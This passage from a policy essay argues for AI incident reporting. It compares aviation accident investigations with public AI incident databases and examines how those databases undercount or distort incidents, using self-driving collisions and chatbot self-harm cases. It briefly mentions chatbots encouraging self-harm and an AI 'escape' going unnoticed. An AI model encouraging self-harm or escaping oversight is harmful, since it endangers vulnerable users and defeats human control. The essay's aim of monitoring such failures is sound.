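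Once a malfunction has done serious harm, aviation's accident investigations are more relevant than its confidential reports. The National Transportation Safety Board brings the manufacturer's engineers into an investigation because they know the aircraft best. The Board's own staff run the investigation, however, and they keep out the parties' lawyers and insurers. In 2024 the Board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed an open investigation with reporters. Federal law bars the parties to a lawsuit for damages from using the Board's report on the cause as evidence, but they may use the facts its investigators collect.

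An AI investigator with the same rule could get franker explanations from a developer's engineers, and the banks could still sue using the logs as evidence. The rule wouldn't cover a message in which an engineer had raised worries before the accident, so companies would still have some reason to discourage engineers from putting such worries in writing.

### What public databases can replace

The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports in May 2026. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review each one. The number of incidents is much smaller because many reports may describe the same event. In October 2025, the database had 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents.

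A database like this needs no cooperation from developers, which avoids the liability problem, but it depends heavily on what journalists cover. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, tested how much that matters using self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and the miles they drive. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

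The researchers then used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as rapid expansion. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. A government relying on the database's statistics would have known almost nothing about the trend in collisions.

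Reading the reports worked better than counting them. The researchers used only the database to identify Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. The Cruise dates matched the period of greatest risk in the state's data. But the researchers did the reading themselves, so the method still needs to be tested with outside experts who haven't seen the answer.

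Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found another problem when they searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase must come from three entries that summarise many cases, one of which draws on OpenAI's own statement about its users. A company that measures a problem and publishes the result can therefore appear to have thousands of times more incidents than one that never checks.

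Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a minimum and separately estimate how many people use a system, to tell a more dangerous product from a more popular one. They don't report a trend when the evidence is too limited. Good official figures would spare them much of this work, and careful companies should want them too. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports McGregor's warning that without such figures, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible.

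A public database can't replace compulsory reports for measuring how often AI fails, or logs for finding out why. It misses any escape that no outsider notices. But a regulator can use it to check for incidents that a developer should have reported and didn't. It also covers the great majority of AI systems, to which no reporting law applies.

Governments could improve these records without waiting for developers. They use a lot of AI themselves, and McGregor argues that this gives them a direct interest in recording its failures. A benefits office whose system wrongly rejects claims has less reason than the supplier to hide the cause. It could publish what happened and use its next contract to require the supplier to hand over the logs.
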